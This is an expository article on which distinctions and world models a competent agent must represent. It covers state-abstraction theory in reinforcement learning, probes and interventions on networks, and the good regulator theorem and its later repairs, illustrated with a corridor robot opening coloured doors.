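# Which internal abstractions optimal behaviour forces on an agent, and which are contingent

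## What it means for a concept to be forced

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as an animal, a thermostat or a chess program. To do a task well, it has to respond differently to some situations, so something inside it has to differ between them. It can ignore other differences, or register them in any number of ways, without doing worse. Researchers in reinforcement learning, control theory, neuroscience and the study of neural networks have asked which distinctions a competent agent must draw, and which it draws only because of its training, its design or luck. Some of their answers are theorems and some are experiments on trained networks. These answers do not always concern the same thing, because people use words such as "model" and "represent" in several senses, so much of the subject consists of defining terms.

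### A robot in a corridor

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. For example, a robot might be in a corridor three cells wide and ten long, open across its whole far end. The *state* is the cell the robot occupies, so there are thirty states. At each step the robot chooses an *action*, which is to move forward, back, left or right. It gets a *reward* of 1 for the move that takes it out of the corridor and nothing before that, and the reward's value falls by a tenth with each move that comes before it. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose actions, based on what it has observed and, if it has several goals, its current goal.

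The *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected total reward obtainable from it. Five moves from the exit, four moves have to come first, so the optimal value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In general it satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V\*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V\*(s′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount, 0.9 in the corridor. *Regret* is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. A robot that steps left and then right again before setting off wastes two moves and gets 0.53 instead of 0.66, a regret of 19 per cent.

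*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) uses a hallway much like this one to introduce *abstraction*, a function that maps detailed states to fewer abstract ones. Side-to-side position makes no difference to how soon the robot gets out, so a function that keeps only the row number turns thirty states into ten without delaying its exit. This function sorts the cells into ten blocks of three, which together form a *partition*. One partition *refines* another if it only splits the other's blocks further. The thirty single cells refine the ten rows, but the three columns do not, because each column cuts across every row. *Aliasing* means giving two different situations the same internal state. A robot that stores only its row aliases the three cells of that row.

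The robot needs fewer than ten blocks to choose its moves, because "forward" is the best move in every cell. It needs to distinguish the rows only if it must keep track of how far away the reward is. How fine an abstraction must be depends on what it has to preserve, and theorists have arranged abstractions in a hierarchy on that basis.

### Forced, idle and optional

Now a door closes off the far end, and it is equally likely to be red or green. The robot opens the door by radio and may send only one signal.

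In one version of the task, signal A opens red doors and signal B opens green ones. A robot that ignores colour gets through half the time, and a robot must tell red from green to get through every time. In a second version, A opens every door and B opens none, so colour is irrelevant, and any robot whose signal depended on it would do worse than one that always sent A. In a third version, A and B work as they did at first, but another signal, C, opens doors of either colour. Telling the colours apart is now optional, because a robot can get through every time either by looking at the door and sending A or B, or by always sending C without looking.

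A concept is *forced* if every system of a stated class that does a stated task to a stated standard has it. It is *contingent* if some systems that meet the standard have it and others lack it. So the colour of the door is forced under the first set of rules and contingent under the other two, where a robot may register the colour even when it has no use for it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't help the rat find food, but may become useful if it wants a good place to climb out.

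A concept is forced if every good design must use it. Many classical results show only that a concept is sufficient, meaning that one good design can use it. For example, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that the standard results on acting under uncertainty show that an optimal controller *can* work from a probability distribution over hidden states, but not that it has to.

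### Four parameters

Whether a concept is forced depends on the task or family of tasks, the class of systems, the tolerated error, and what "represent" means.

Which concepts are forced depends most obviously on the family of tasks. An agent that must do well on every task in a family has to draw the distinctions that each one forces, so adding tasks can add forced concepts but cannot remove any. As Nayebi notes, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

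The class of systems may include every system that does the task, only neural networks of a certain design, or only systems with a *minimal representation*, one that draws no distinctions beyond those the task needs. A claim about what all perfect predictors contain must also hold for those that use lookup tables. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

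Whether a concept is forced also depends on how much error is tolerated. Suppose that only one door in a hundred is red. A robot that always sends B gets through 99 times in 100, so the colour is no longer forced if the standard allows 5 per cent regret, though it still is if the standard allows none. It also matters whether the limit on regret applies to each task separately or to the average, because an agent can fail a rare task completely and still have low average regret.

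*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that specifies all four parameters. The tasks are sequences of subgoals, up to a given length, in an environment that the agent observes fully. The class is every deterministic policy, whatever its training or architecture. The standard is a maximum failure rate on every goal, relative to the best possible agent. The sense of "represent" is that the policy alone determines an approximation of the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another. The conclusion does not hold if the tasks are limited to goals that the agent must reach with its next action. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal at all such goals but whose policy contains no information about those probabilities.

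Strictly, a "world model" is that approximation of the transition probabilities, but people use the term much more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists dynamics predictors, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and Li and colleagues apply the term to a network that encodes only the current state of the world, not the effects of actions.

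### Five senses of "represent"

Someone who says the robot represents the colour of the door could mean any of five things. These range roughly from weak to strong, depending on how much each implies about the robot's insides.

1. An observer could work out the colour from what the robot does across enough tasks, without opening it up. This is the sense in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, who stress that it does not show what the agent uses the model for.
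2. The robot's memory is in a different state after a red door than after a green one. The difference may be scrambled beyond anyone's ability to read it.
3. A simple probe, a small model trained for the purpose, can read the colour off the robot's internal activity.
4. The internal difference is causally used: change it, and the robot sends a different signal.
5. The colour has a particular format or geometry, for instance a single direction in the space of internal activity, at a certain angle to the direction for shape.

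Information can be present but hard to read. Baker and colleagues cite the retina, whose output contains enough information to identify an object, although a simple decoder can extract the object's identity only from later stages of the visual system. Information that is easy to read can also go unused. When a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many of its neurons may carry information about direction even if only some of them contribute to the judgement.

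The order is not strict. Baker and colleagues warn that their levels (information, usable information, information in use) do not nest neatly. For example, biologists have long known that certain cells in a frog's brain drive its strike at prey, but they still argue about what those cells encode and in what format. A difference in memory also need not show in behaviour, although a difference in behaviour requires some internal difference.

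Theorems mostly address the two weakest senses. Nayebi proves, for example, that an agent with low enough regret cannot use the same memory state to represent histories that call for opposite, confident bets about the future. Theorems establish much less about format. Under Nayebi's conditions, two agents with minimal memories must draw the same distinctions, so each memory state of one corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other, but the agents can encode those states differently. Researchers test readability with probes and use with interventions, and they study geometry by comparing the probes themselves. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), for instance, treats the weights of each trained probe as a direction and studies how the directions for different moral concepts relate.

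Sometimes the class of systems alone determines whether a concept is readable. Suppose the robot runs on a network whose last step compares two weighted sums of its internal activity and sends A or B according to which is larger. If the robot never errs under the first set of rules, the difference between the sums is already a simple test for colour, so a successful probe on the last layer must exist. Li and colleagues regard such cases as uninteresting because the output reveals the concept. They call a model "emergent" only if no comparably simple function could read that model off the output.

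### How a probe and an intervention work

To build a probe for the colour of the door, a researcher runs the trained robot past many doors, records its internal activity, and labels each record "red" or "green". Keeping the robot's network fixed, the researcher then trains a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, to predict the label from the activity, and tests it on records left out of training. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) counts a probe as successful when its average error on these held-out records falls below a set threshold, and shows that success guarantees that the activity contains a certain amount of information about the property. But the network may never use that information, because a probe only detects a correlation, as *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) emphasises.

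An intervention tests whether the network uses a piece of information. The researcher changes the internal activity partway through the computation, lets the rest of the network run on the altered values, and observes the output. For a clean test, Harding requires that the change reduce the information about colour for every probe that plausibly resembles the way the rest of the network reads it, and that it leave other properties, such as the distance to the door, as they were. If the robot now performs worse, it was using the colour. Researchers can also push a value in a chosen direction. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text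 when it was fixed at one.

Under Harding's criteria, a system represents something relative to a task. For example, it represents the colour *for opening doors*. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes the definition less general, since it changes with every new task. This objection is easy to meet for questions about forcing, because the task can be part of the claim that a concept is forced, while "represent" keeps the same meaning throughout.

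A claim that a concept is forced covers a whole class of systems, but probes and interventions test only particular networks. Experiments can therefore refute the claim by finding one competent system that lacks the concept, but finding the concept in many systems cannot establish that all of them must have it. That requires an argument about the class. Showing that a system lacks the concept also takes care, because a failed probe shows only that the concept is absent in the format the probe can read, and it may be present in another.

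### Where contingency comes from

Ties between equally good solutions are one source of contingency. When signal C opens every door, looking and not looking earn the same reward, so the definition of optimal behaviour doesn't determine which the agent does. Textbook definitions of the best policy usually stipulate how to break ties. Abel, for example, has the agent use "any fixed method".

When several cues work equally well for a task, the training path determines which one a trained system relies on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a small maze. For some of them the goal was a yellow line, which an agent could recognise by colour or by shape. These agents were then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. In one set of 100 agents that differed only in their random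 seed, many preferred a green line to the yellow gem and others preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this difference to the colour channels of the image. Yellow on a screen combines red and green light, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel will go for a green line because of its colour rather than its shape. All these cues worked during training, so the task did not favour any of them. The seed set both the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of experience. Either way, the cue an agent relied on was contingent, and ordinary performance on the training task would not have revealed which one it was.

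Architecture, in a broad sense that includes the body, is a different kind of source because it changes what the agent needs to represent. Baker and colleagues describe a walking robot whose legs suit so many kinds of ground that it can cross rough terrain without any internal record of the texture, even though the texture is relevant to the task. The corridor robot's camera could have a similar effect. If the camera faces the door when the robot sends its signal, the robot doesn't need to remember the door's colour. If the camera sees the door only at the start, from the opposite end of the corridor, the robot has to remember the colour the whole way. A lasting memory of the colour is therefore contingent across all robots that open the door every time, but forced among those with the second kind of camera.

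## One task: which states must be told apart

The simplest case is an agent that has one task and can see everything relevant to it, like the corridor robot before the door closed. This agent needs no memory, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Researchers call such a task a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount. An optimal agent in a single MDP never needs to sort the states into more blocks than it has actions, however many states there are. When several actions tie for best, different agents can group the states differently and do equally well. An agent may need finer distinctions to learn the task than to perform it.

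### Five conditions for merging states

Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Five moves from the exit of the corridor, Q\* is 0.66 for a step forward, 0.59 for a step to the side and 0.53 for a step back. Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent instead follows some policy π after taking action a.

Researchers had already proposed many rules for merging states when *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted them into five types, according to what the merged states must have in common.

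| Type | What the states in a block share | Fewest blocks in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | For each action, the reward and the probability of landing in each block | 10 |
| Same Q under every policy | Q^π(s, a) for every action and every policy | 10 or 30, depending on which policies count |
| Same optimal Q | Q\*(s, a) for every action | 10 |
| Same best action and value | The best action and the optimal value | 10 |
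| Same best action | The best action | 1 |

An abstraction that meets one condition in the table also meets every condition below it, an ordering that Abel restates as a theorem. Each condition therefore permits at least as much merging as the one above it. One step in this ordering needs a qualification, given below.

In the corridor the optimal value differs from row to row, so every condition except the last distinguishes all ten rows. Other tasks show how the remaining types differ. Suppose that in one state the only action gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task, while in another it gives no reward but leads to a reward of 1 on the next move. With a discount factor of 0.9, both actions are worth 0.9, so the two states have the same optimal Q but different models.

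Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes a grid world in which the agent can also change a colour or advance a counter. Neither helps it reach the goal. Advancing the counter always gives a reward of −1, but the reward for changing the colour depends on the current colour. With a hundred colours and a hundred counter readings, each grid position comes in 10,000 versions. Under the same-optimal-Q condition, the agent can ignore the counter but must still distinguish the hundred colours, because the colour affects the value of a suboptimal action. If it needs to preserve only the best action and its value, it can merge all 10,000 versions. If it needs to preserve only the best action, it can also drop one of the two grid coordinates.

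### Bisimulation

A same-model abstraction is also called a *bisimulation*. In the definition given in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), any two states s and s′ in the same block must satisfy, for every action a and every block C,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)  and  Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s, a) = Σ_{u∈C} P(u | s′, a).

An agent that knows only its current block can then predict its next reward and next block as well as one that knows the exact state. The idea grew out of older work on *lumpability*, the condition that grouping the states of a random process leaves a process whose future still depends only on its present.

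Whether two states belong together depends on how the other states are grouped, so one way to find the coarsest bisimulation is to group states by their rewards and then keep splitting the groups. In the corridor, moving forward gives a reward of 1 from the row next to the exit and 0 from every other row, so that row splits off first. The row behind it splits off next, because it is the only row from which moving forward leads to the row next to the exit. The splitting continues back to the closed end and stops with ten groups, each containing all the cells of one row.

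*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes bisimulation as one of the strictest forms of state abstraction. Every MDP has exactly one coarsest bisimulation, but it may not have exactly one coarsest abstraction that meets the condition for acting optimally.

The classical theorem that states with the same model have the same Q under every policy fails if "every policy" includes policies that respond to irrelevant detail. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample. In the corridor, suppose the robot takes one step forward from row five, then follows a policy that moves forward in the left-hand column and backward in the right-hand one. If it starts in the left-hand cell, it reaches the exit and gets 0.66, but if it starts in the right-hand cell, it turns back and gets nothing. The two cells therefore have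 the same model but different Q-values under this policy. Taken literally, "same Q under every policy" separates all thirty cells. The implication does hold for policies that treat states with the same model alike, and states with the same model still have the same optimal Q, so the rest of the order still holds.

### What optimal action forces

Let A\*(s) be the set of optimal actions in state s. It has more than one member when actions tie. An agent that knows only its block must do the same thing in every state of that block. To be optimal in all of them, it needs an action that belongs to A\*(s) for every s in the block. Conversely, if every block has such an action, an agent that takes it is optimal everywhere. So an optimal policy can run on a partition exactly when

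⋂_{s∈B} A\*(s) ≠ ∅ for every block B.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because every action the agent might pick would have to be optimal in every state of the block. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) uses this condition to decide when an agent can ignore part of its input.

So two states with no optimal action in common must be in different blocks. Two states that share an optimal action can be in the same block, since a partition that merges just those two and leaves every other state on its own meets the condition.

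It also follows that an optimal agent needs no more blocks than it has actions, because it can group states by the action it takes in them. A robot with four moves needs at most four blocks, even in a maze with a million cells. This count covers only the distinctions reflected in the robot's choices. Working out which block a cell belongs to may take a lot of computation, and the condition doesn't restrict how the robot does it.

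Optimal behaviour can depend on the same information in one part of a task and not in another. Jong and Stone tested this in a standard problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. The taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination together give 500 states. They trained an agent from scratch 25 times and used a statistical test to find where a single action was optimal for every destination. While the passenger was waiting in the upper left corner, the destination was irrelevant in every cell, since the taxi had to go to the passenger first. Once the passenger was aboard, the destination mattered everywhere except in four cells at the bottom, where the walls made north an optimal move for every destination.

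The condition assumes that the agent must be optimal from every state. If it always starts in the same place, the states it never enters no longer matter. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related effect by relaxing the same-model condition and weighting states by how often a given policy visits them. The resulting abstractions can be much smaller than bisimulations, but they depend on the policy. In one example, an infinite chain of states collapses into a single block if the policy always moves right, but not if it always moves left.

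### Ties

Suppose a room has three cells in a row, with an exit at each end. The optimal actions are {left} in the left cell, {left, right} in the middle cell and {right} in the right cell. The end cells share no optimal action, so they must be in different blocks, but the middle cell can join either. There are therefore two minimal partitions, and neither refines the other.

An agent that groups the middle cell with the left end performs as well as one that groups it with the right end, and both use the same number of groups. The only distinction they share is between the two ends. This shared distinction does not partition the room, because an agent can group the middle cell with either end but must tell the ends apart. In general, the forced distinctions of a task form a list of pairs of states, and there may be no single "forced concept" that sorts all the states into blocks.

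An agent may also have to draw some distinction even though no particular pair of states must be told apart. Suppose a robot faces three doors and can send three signals. The first door opens to A or B, the second to B or C, and the third to A or C. Any two doors share a signal, so the robot can treat any two as the same. But no signal opens all three, so the robot must split them, and there are three equally good ways to do it. A researcher who looked inside one robot and found that it set the third door apart from the others would be wrong to conclude that every competent robot does.

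The fewest blocks a partition can have and still allow optimal behaviour is the size of the smallest set of actions that includes an optimal one for every state. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that any policy on a coarser abstraction has an equivalent on one that refines it, so a partition that allows optimal behaviour still does when its blocks are split further. The partitions that allow optimal behaviour are therefore the minimal ones and all their refinements.

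The same-best-action type in the table does not show this because it starts from one optimal policy, in which the ties are already broken. Some ways of breaking ties can leave more blocks than necessary. For example, if the optimal actions are {a, b} in one state and {a, c} in another, a policy that picks b in the first and c in the second puts the two states in separate blocks, although they could have shared a block if the policy had picked a in both.

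Ties can also lead an optimal agent to draw useless distinctions. Suppose the robot in the three-cell room goes left from the middle by day and right by night. It is still optimal, though the time of day has no bearing on its task. Luo and colleagues use a case like this to show a weakness in methods that judge the similarity of two states by what happens under the agent's own policy. These methods can treat states that differ only in irrelevant detail as different, because the policy picks different optimal actions in them and those actions bring different immediate rewards.

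Redundant information creates another kind of contingency. Jong and Stone point out that if an input contains two copies of a variable the agent needs, the agent can ignore either copy but not both. As long as the copies agree, agents that read different ones draw the same distinctions between the states they meet. Their distinctions can differ only when the copies disagree, as colour and shape did in the experiment with the yellow gem.

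### Acting and learning

An agent that still has to find the optimal policy may need more blocks than one that already knows it. To plan on an abstraction, the agent treats each block as a single state, whose rewards and transitions are weighted averages over the states inside. This averaging can hide information the agent needs to find the optimal policy.

Jong and Stone give a small example of a general point they credit to Andrew McCallum. An agent makes two moves, each left or right. Going left first gives no reward and leads to a rich room, where either move gives a reward of 3. Going right first gives 1 and leads to a poor room, where right gives 1 and left gives nothing. A trained agent can get the best total, 3, without telling the rooms apart, by going left first and then right in either room. But if a learner merges the rooms, both first moves seem to lead to the same place, so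 it prefers the one that gives 1 immediately and ends up in the poor room with a total of 2.

Walsh and colleagues report that planning on any of the first four types in the table gives a policy that is optimal in the original task, but planning on a same-best-action abstraction may not. They also report that Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent adjusts its estimates of Q\* after each step, converges to an optimal policy with the first three types. If merged states share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never converge unless the agent's behaviour while learning is fixed, but the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. If they share only the best action, Q-learning can converge to a worse policy.

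These failures don't always happen. If the corridor robot merges all thirty cells and plans on the result, it still finds that forward is best, because no other move is ever rewarded. The failures also depend on how the agent learns. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly among policies, without estimating values, may still work on a same-best-action abstraction. So the extra distinctions are forced only on certain kinds of learner.

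Even specialists can blur the difference between acting and learning. Abel writes in one place that merging states with the same best action does "not always preserve the optimal policy", and in another that it gives the smallest task that preserves that policy. The first statement is about the policy an agent finds by planning on the merged task. The second is true only of the policies the agent could represent on that task, and only if ties are broken well.

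*Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (Cao and Zhou, 2024) describes an intermediate abstraction, which keeps the differences between actions' Q-values and discards their overall level. For example, a hospital deciding which patients to discharge first needs to know how much an extra day in bed would lower each patient's risk of readmission, but not how high the risk is. Unlike an abstraction that keeps only the best action, this one records how much value a wrong action would lose. Cao and Zhou warn that planning on the merged states can still go wrong. Their own method uses the full state while estimating the differences.

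This complicates the study of trained systems. If a corridor robot learned by estimating values, a probe might well find the distance to the exit inside it, even though the robot only moves forward. The robot's way of learning may have forced it to represent that distance, even though the task didn't.

A network can learn a good abstraction without being trained for one. Luo and colleagues tested five methods that train a network so that distances between its internal states match a measure based on bisimulation, using 370 configurations of simulated control tasks with added distractions. In the image-based tasks, more than 92 per cent of the pixels were irrelevant. An exact bisimulation measure would in theory ignore such distractions completely, but when they isolated the distance-matching part of the training, it did little to help the networks filter out noise. Two simpler methods were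 surprisingly competitive. One learned from reward alone, and the other also learned to predict its reward and its own next internal state.

### Tolerating some loss

In a realistic task, hardly any two states have exactly the same values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore let an agent merge states whose optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. If the agent plans on the merged task and follows the plan, its loss from any state is at most

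2ε RMax / (1 − γ)²,

where RMax is the largest reward available in a single step. With ε = 0.01, RMax = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2. An agent that got the largest reward at every step would collect 10.

The proof shows how a difference of 0.01 can grow to 2. Averaging within a block shifts a Q-value by at most ε, and similar errors at later steps add to this, so the planned Q-values are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.1. The agent may overrate the action it picks by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2 on a single choice. It may make such a choice at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most ten times as large, which is 2.

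The guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 200, although no agent could collect more than 100. Even at γ = 0.9, the bound is useless in the corridor, where the total reward can't exceed 1. The actual loss can also be smaller than the bound. Merging the two rows farthest from the exit loses no reward, even though the values of moving forward from them differ by about 0.04. In Abel's experiments on several tasks, a larger ε meant fewer states and more loss, at a rate that varied from task to task.

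So the bound only identifies merges that are safe. To find which distinctions are forced, we have to calculate how much the best shared action would lose. In the three-cell room, a robot that always goes left gets 0.81 from the right-hand cell instead of 1. A robot that doesn't choose at random therefore has to tell the ends apart only if the standard allows a loss of less than 0.19.

Approximation also creates contingency where there are no ties. Suppose three states have Q-values of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for some action, and ε is 0.01. The middle state can be grouped with either neighbour, but all three can't be grouped together. Abel avoids this by sorting Q-values into intervals of a fixed width, which always gives a proper partition. But two states with nearly identical Q-values can then fall on opposite sides of a boundary whose position is a matter of choice.

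### Longer actions

In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a multi-step piece of behaviour, such as going to the kitchen, with a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for stopping. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that combine a state abstraction with options that start inside one block and stop on leaving it. In a building with four rooms, for instance, each room might be a block and each option a way of leaving it. The agent chooses an option knowing only which room it is in, but the policy inside the option can use the exact cell.

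They prove four sufficient conditions for such an agent to be able to act nearly optimally, and a separate necessary one. Abel (2020) explains the sufficient conditions in a blog post with the same title. The central one is that every block has an option that, from every state in the block, does almost as well as the best way through it. If the shortfall is never more than ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 0.1 with the numbers used above. Two of the others require the option to resemble the best one in more detail, either in the rewards it collects and where it leads, or in when and where it stops. The last requires the abstract task to be an approximate copy of the original.

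If an agent assigns one option to each block and never loses more than η from any state, then each option must be within η of the best way through its block, from every state in the block. Otherwise the agent would lose more than η from some state, even if it acted optimally after leaving the block. With η = 0, this necessary condition is the shared-optimal-action condition with options in place of actions.

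Abel concludes that the bounds depend only on the options, not on the quality of the state abstraction. In an extreme case, the whole building can be one block with a single option, whose inner policy is the optimal policy. The part of the agent that chooses options then distinguishes no states, but the agent still acts optimally because the option's inner policy distinguishes them. States with no optimal action in common still have to be told apart somewhere in the agent, and a researcher who looked only at the part that chooses options could easily conclude that they aren't.

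### When the task changes

The coarsest abstraction that works for one task may be useless for the next. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) compares how well two kinds of abstraction carry over to new tasks. A *value-predictive* abstraction keeps enough information to predict the values of states or actions under a particular policy. A *reward-predictive* one keeps enough to predict the expected reward at each step of any sequence of actions. Every bisimulation is reward-predictive.

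Sometimes one abstraction preserves both reward sequences and values. Lehnert and Littman use a three-by-three grid in which entering the right-hand column gives a reward of 1. Merging the states in each column leaves three abstract states. An agent that starts in the left-hand column and moves right, down and right receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 in both the full and the reduced grid. States in the same column also have the same value for an agent that moves at random.

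The two kinds of abstraction can treat the earlier pair of states differently. One state gives a reward of 0.9 immediately, and the other gives a reward of 1 a move later. Both are worth 0.9, so a value-predictive abstraction can merge them. If the later reward doubles in a new task, one state is worth 0.9 and the other 1.8, and an agent that merged them can no longer predict both values correctly. A reward-predictive abstraction already keeps them separate, so the agent only has to learn the new reward.

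Lehnert and Littman ran simulations in which the transitions, the rewards and the best policy changed between tasks. Agents that reused a reward-predictive abstraction needed less data to find an optimal policy than agents that learned about every state separately. The advantage depends on the new task preserving the old equivalences. If the corridor's exit moves from the far end to the left-hand wall, only side-to-side position matters, and a robot that kept only its row no longer has that information. A robot that must be able to reach either exit has to keep both coordinates.

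## Regulators: the claim that good control requires a model

An agent can sort states into the right blocks without having anything worth calling a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove a much stronger claim from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. They wanted engineers to treat model-making as compulsory, and they hoped to found a "theoretical neurology", since a brain regulates its owner's survival.

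Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker claim than the slogan that good control requires a model, but people still cite the slogan. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses it to argue that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that every effective regulator, even a thermostat, contains a model.

### The theorem of 1970

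A regulator takes an action R in response to the state S of some system, and the two together determine an outcome Z. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the bird's flight and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits. They count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

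H(Z) = −Σ_z p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy H(Z) is zero if the outcome Z is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that minimises H(Z) chooses its action as a deterministic function of the state, R = h(S).

The robot at the coloured doors illustrates the proof. Signal A opens red doors, signal B opens green ones, and the colours are equally likely. Suppose the robot always sends B to a green door but tosses a coin between A and B at a red one. Then the door opens three times in four, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. Sending A to red doors more often moves probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, which always lowers entropy. If the robot always sends A to red doors, the entropy is zero.

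In general, if a regulator mixed two actions that led to different outcomes in the same state, a shift of this kind would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, but it can still choose among them at random. For instance, if a signal C opens doors of either colour, the robot can toss a coin between A and C at a red door and get through every time. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex" and concede that they need not be models. If an optimal regulator does not randomise in this way, its action is a function of the state.

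### Why a function is not a model

A function must give the same action whenever the state is the same, but it can also give that action in other states, so the robot that always sends C without looking at the door passes the test. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes this point about constant policies in general, and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that tells us little about models. Requiring the regulator to be the "simplest" doesn't help, because that excludes only randomness. A robot that looks at the door and sends A or B and a robot that always sends C count as equally simple. The theorem therefore doesn't require the regulator to distinguish between any states.

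In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objects that the proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly. A regulator that merely copied the state into its action would then count as a model of the system.

A controller can also produce a low-entropy outcome and still fail. A robot that sends B to every red door and A to every green one never gets through, so its outcome has zero entropy. Yet it has as much information about the doors as a robot that always gets through. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) generalizes this with two controllers, one that corrects a disturbance and another that inverts the correction. They score identically on every information measure in the paper's profile, but without noise the first always succeeds and the second always fails.

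### Storing information before the game is known

Wentworth first repairs the theorem by giving the regulator some data X instead of the state. How well it can do then depends on X only through the *posterior distribution* P(S | X), the probabilities of the possible states given the data. An optimal regulator with no superfluous variation acts as if it had worked out this distribution and forgotten the data. Wentworth shows this for regulators that maximise expected utility, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends it to those that minimise entropy. The latter stresses that these results are about behaviour. They relate a regulator's outputs to its inputs without specifying how it gets from one to the other.

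Wentworth's main result does apply to the regulator's internals, because it requires the regulator to remember something. Suppose the corridor robot photographs the door from the opposite end, in poor light, and can't see it again. It stores some information M about the photograph. It learns which signals are available only when it arrives. A and B work as before, but there may also be a signal C that opens either door with some probability, and the robot learns that probability on arrival too.

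A blurred photograph and a dark one might each make the door 90 per cent likely to be red, while a third photograph makes it 60 per cent likely. If C is never available, the robot should send A after all three, so it can store the same thing each time. If C might turn out to work 75 per cent of the time, the robot should send A after the first two photographs and C after the third. It then has to store something that distinguishes 90 per cent from 60 per cent, but it never has to store whether the photograph was blurred or dark.

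The general argument calls the later information Y and treats it as choosing the game that the agent will play. If Y says nothing about the state, the best action is the one that maximises

Σ_s P(s | X) u(s, Y, R),

where u is the utility of the result. Data with the same posterior pose the same problem in every game, so the same actions are best. Wentworth then assumes that the set of games is rich enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one game has different best actions. An agent that stored the same thing for both posteriors would act the same way in that game and do worse than it could have after one of them. It must therefore store different things. Finally, he assumes that the agent stores as little information as it can while remaining optimal, so it doesn't separate data that have the same posterior. It follows that

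M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

Wentworth proves this when each problem has a single best strategy. When strategies can tie, the agent must distinguish two posteriors when some game has no action that is best under both, much as in a single task.

A robot that keeps the whole photograph also plays every game optimally, and its memory also differs whenever the posterior does. So with enough games, every optimal agent of this kind must distinguish between posteriors, and requiring minimal storage only removes the extra information. The encoding remains free, since the robot could store 90 per cent as a number, a voltage or an arbitrary code. The stored posterior is a *belief state*, a probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. It is not a world model in the strict sense, because it need not include how actions change the state.

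### Selection theorems

In September 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme built around results like this one. A *selection theorem* derives a system's internal structure from the fact that it performs well. Wentworth wanted to know what kinds of agent would be favoured by natural selection, neural network training or economic competition across a broad class of environments. The answer should cover what sort of object represents the agent's goals and its picture of the world, how these connect to its inputs and outputs, and which physical parts they correspond to.

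He counted several older results as partial selection theorems. Coherence theorems, for example, show that an agent that never accepts a set of bets guaranteed to lose money acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler who repeatedly stakes part of their wealth chooses each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of that wealth. Gamblers who do this almost certainly grow richer in the long run than those who follow other rules, so competition would favour them whether or not there is a good reason to care about the logarithm of wealth.

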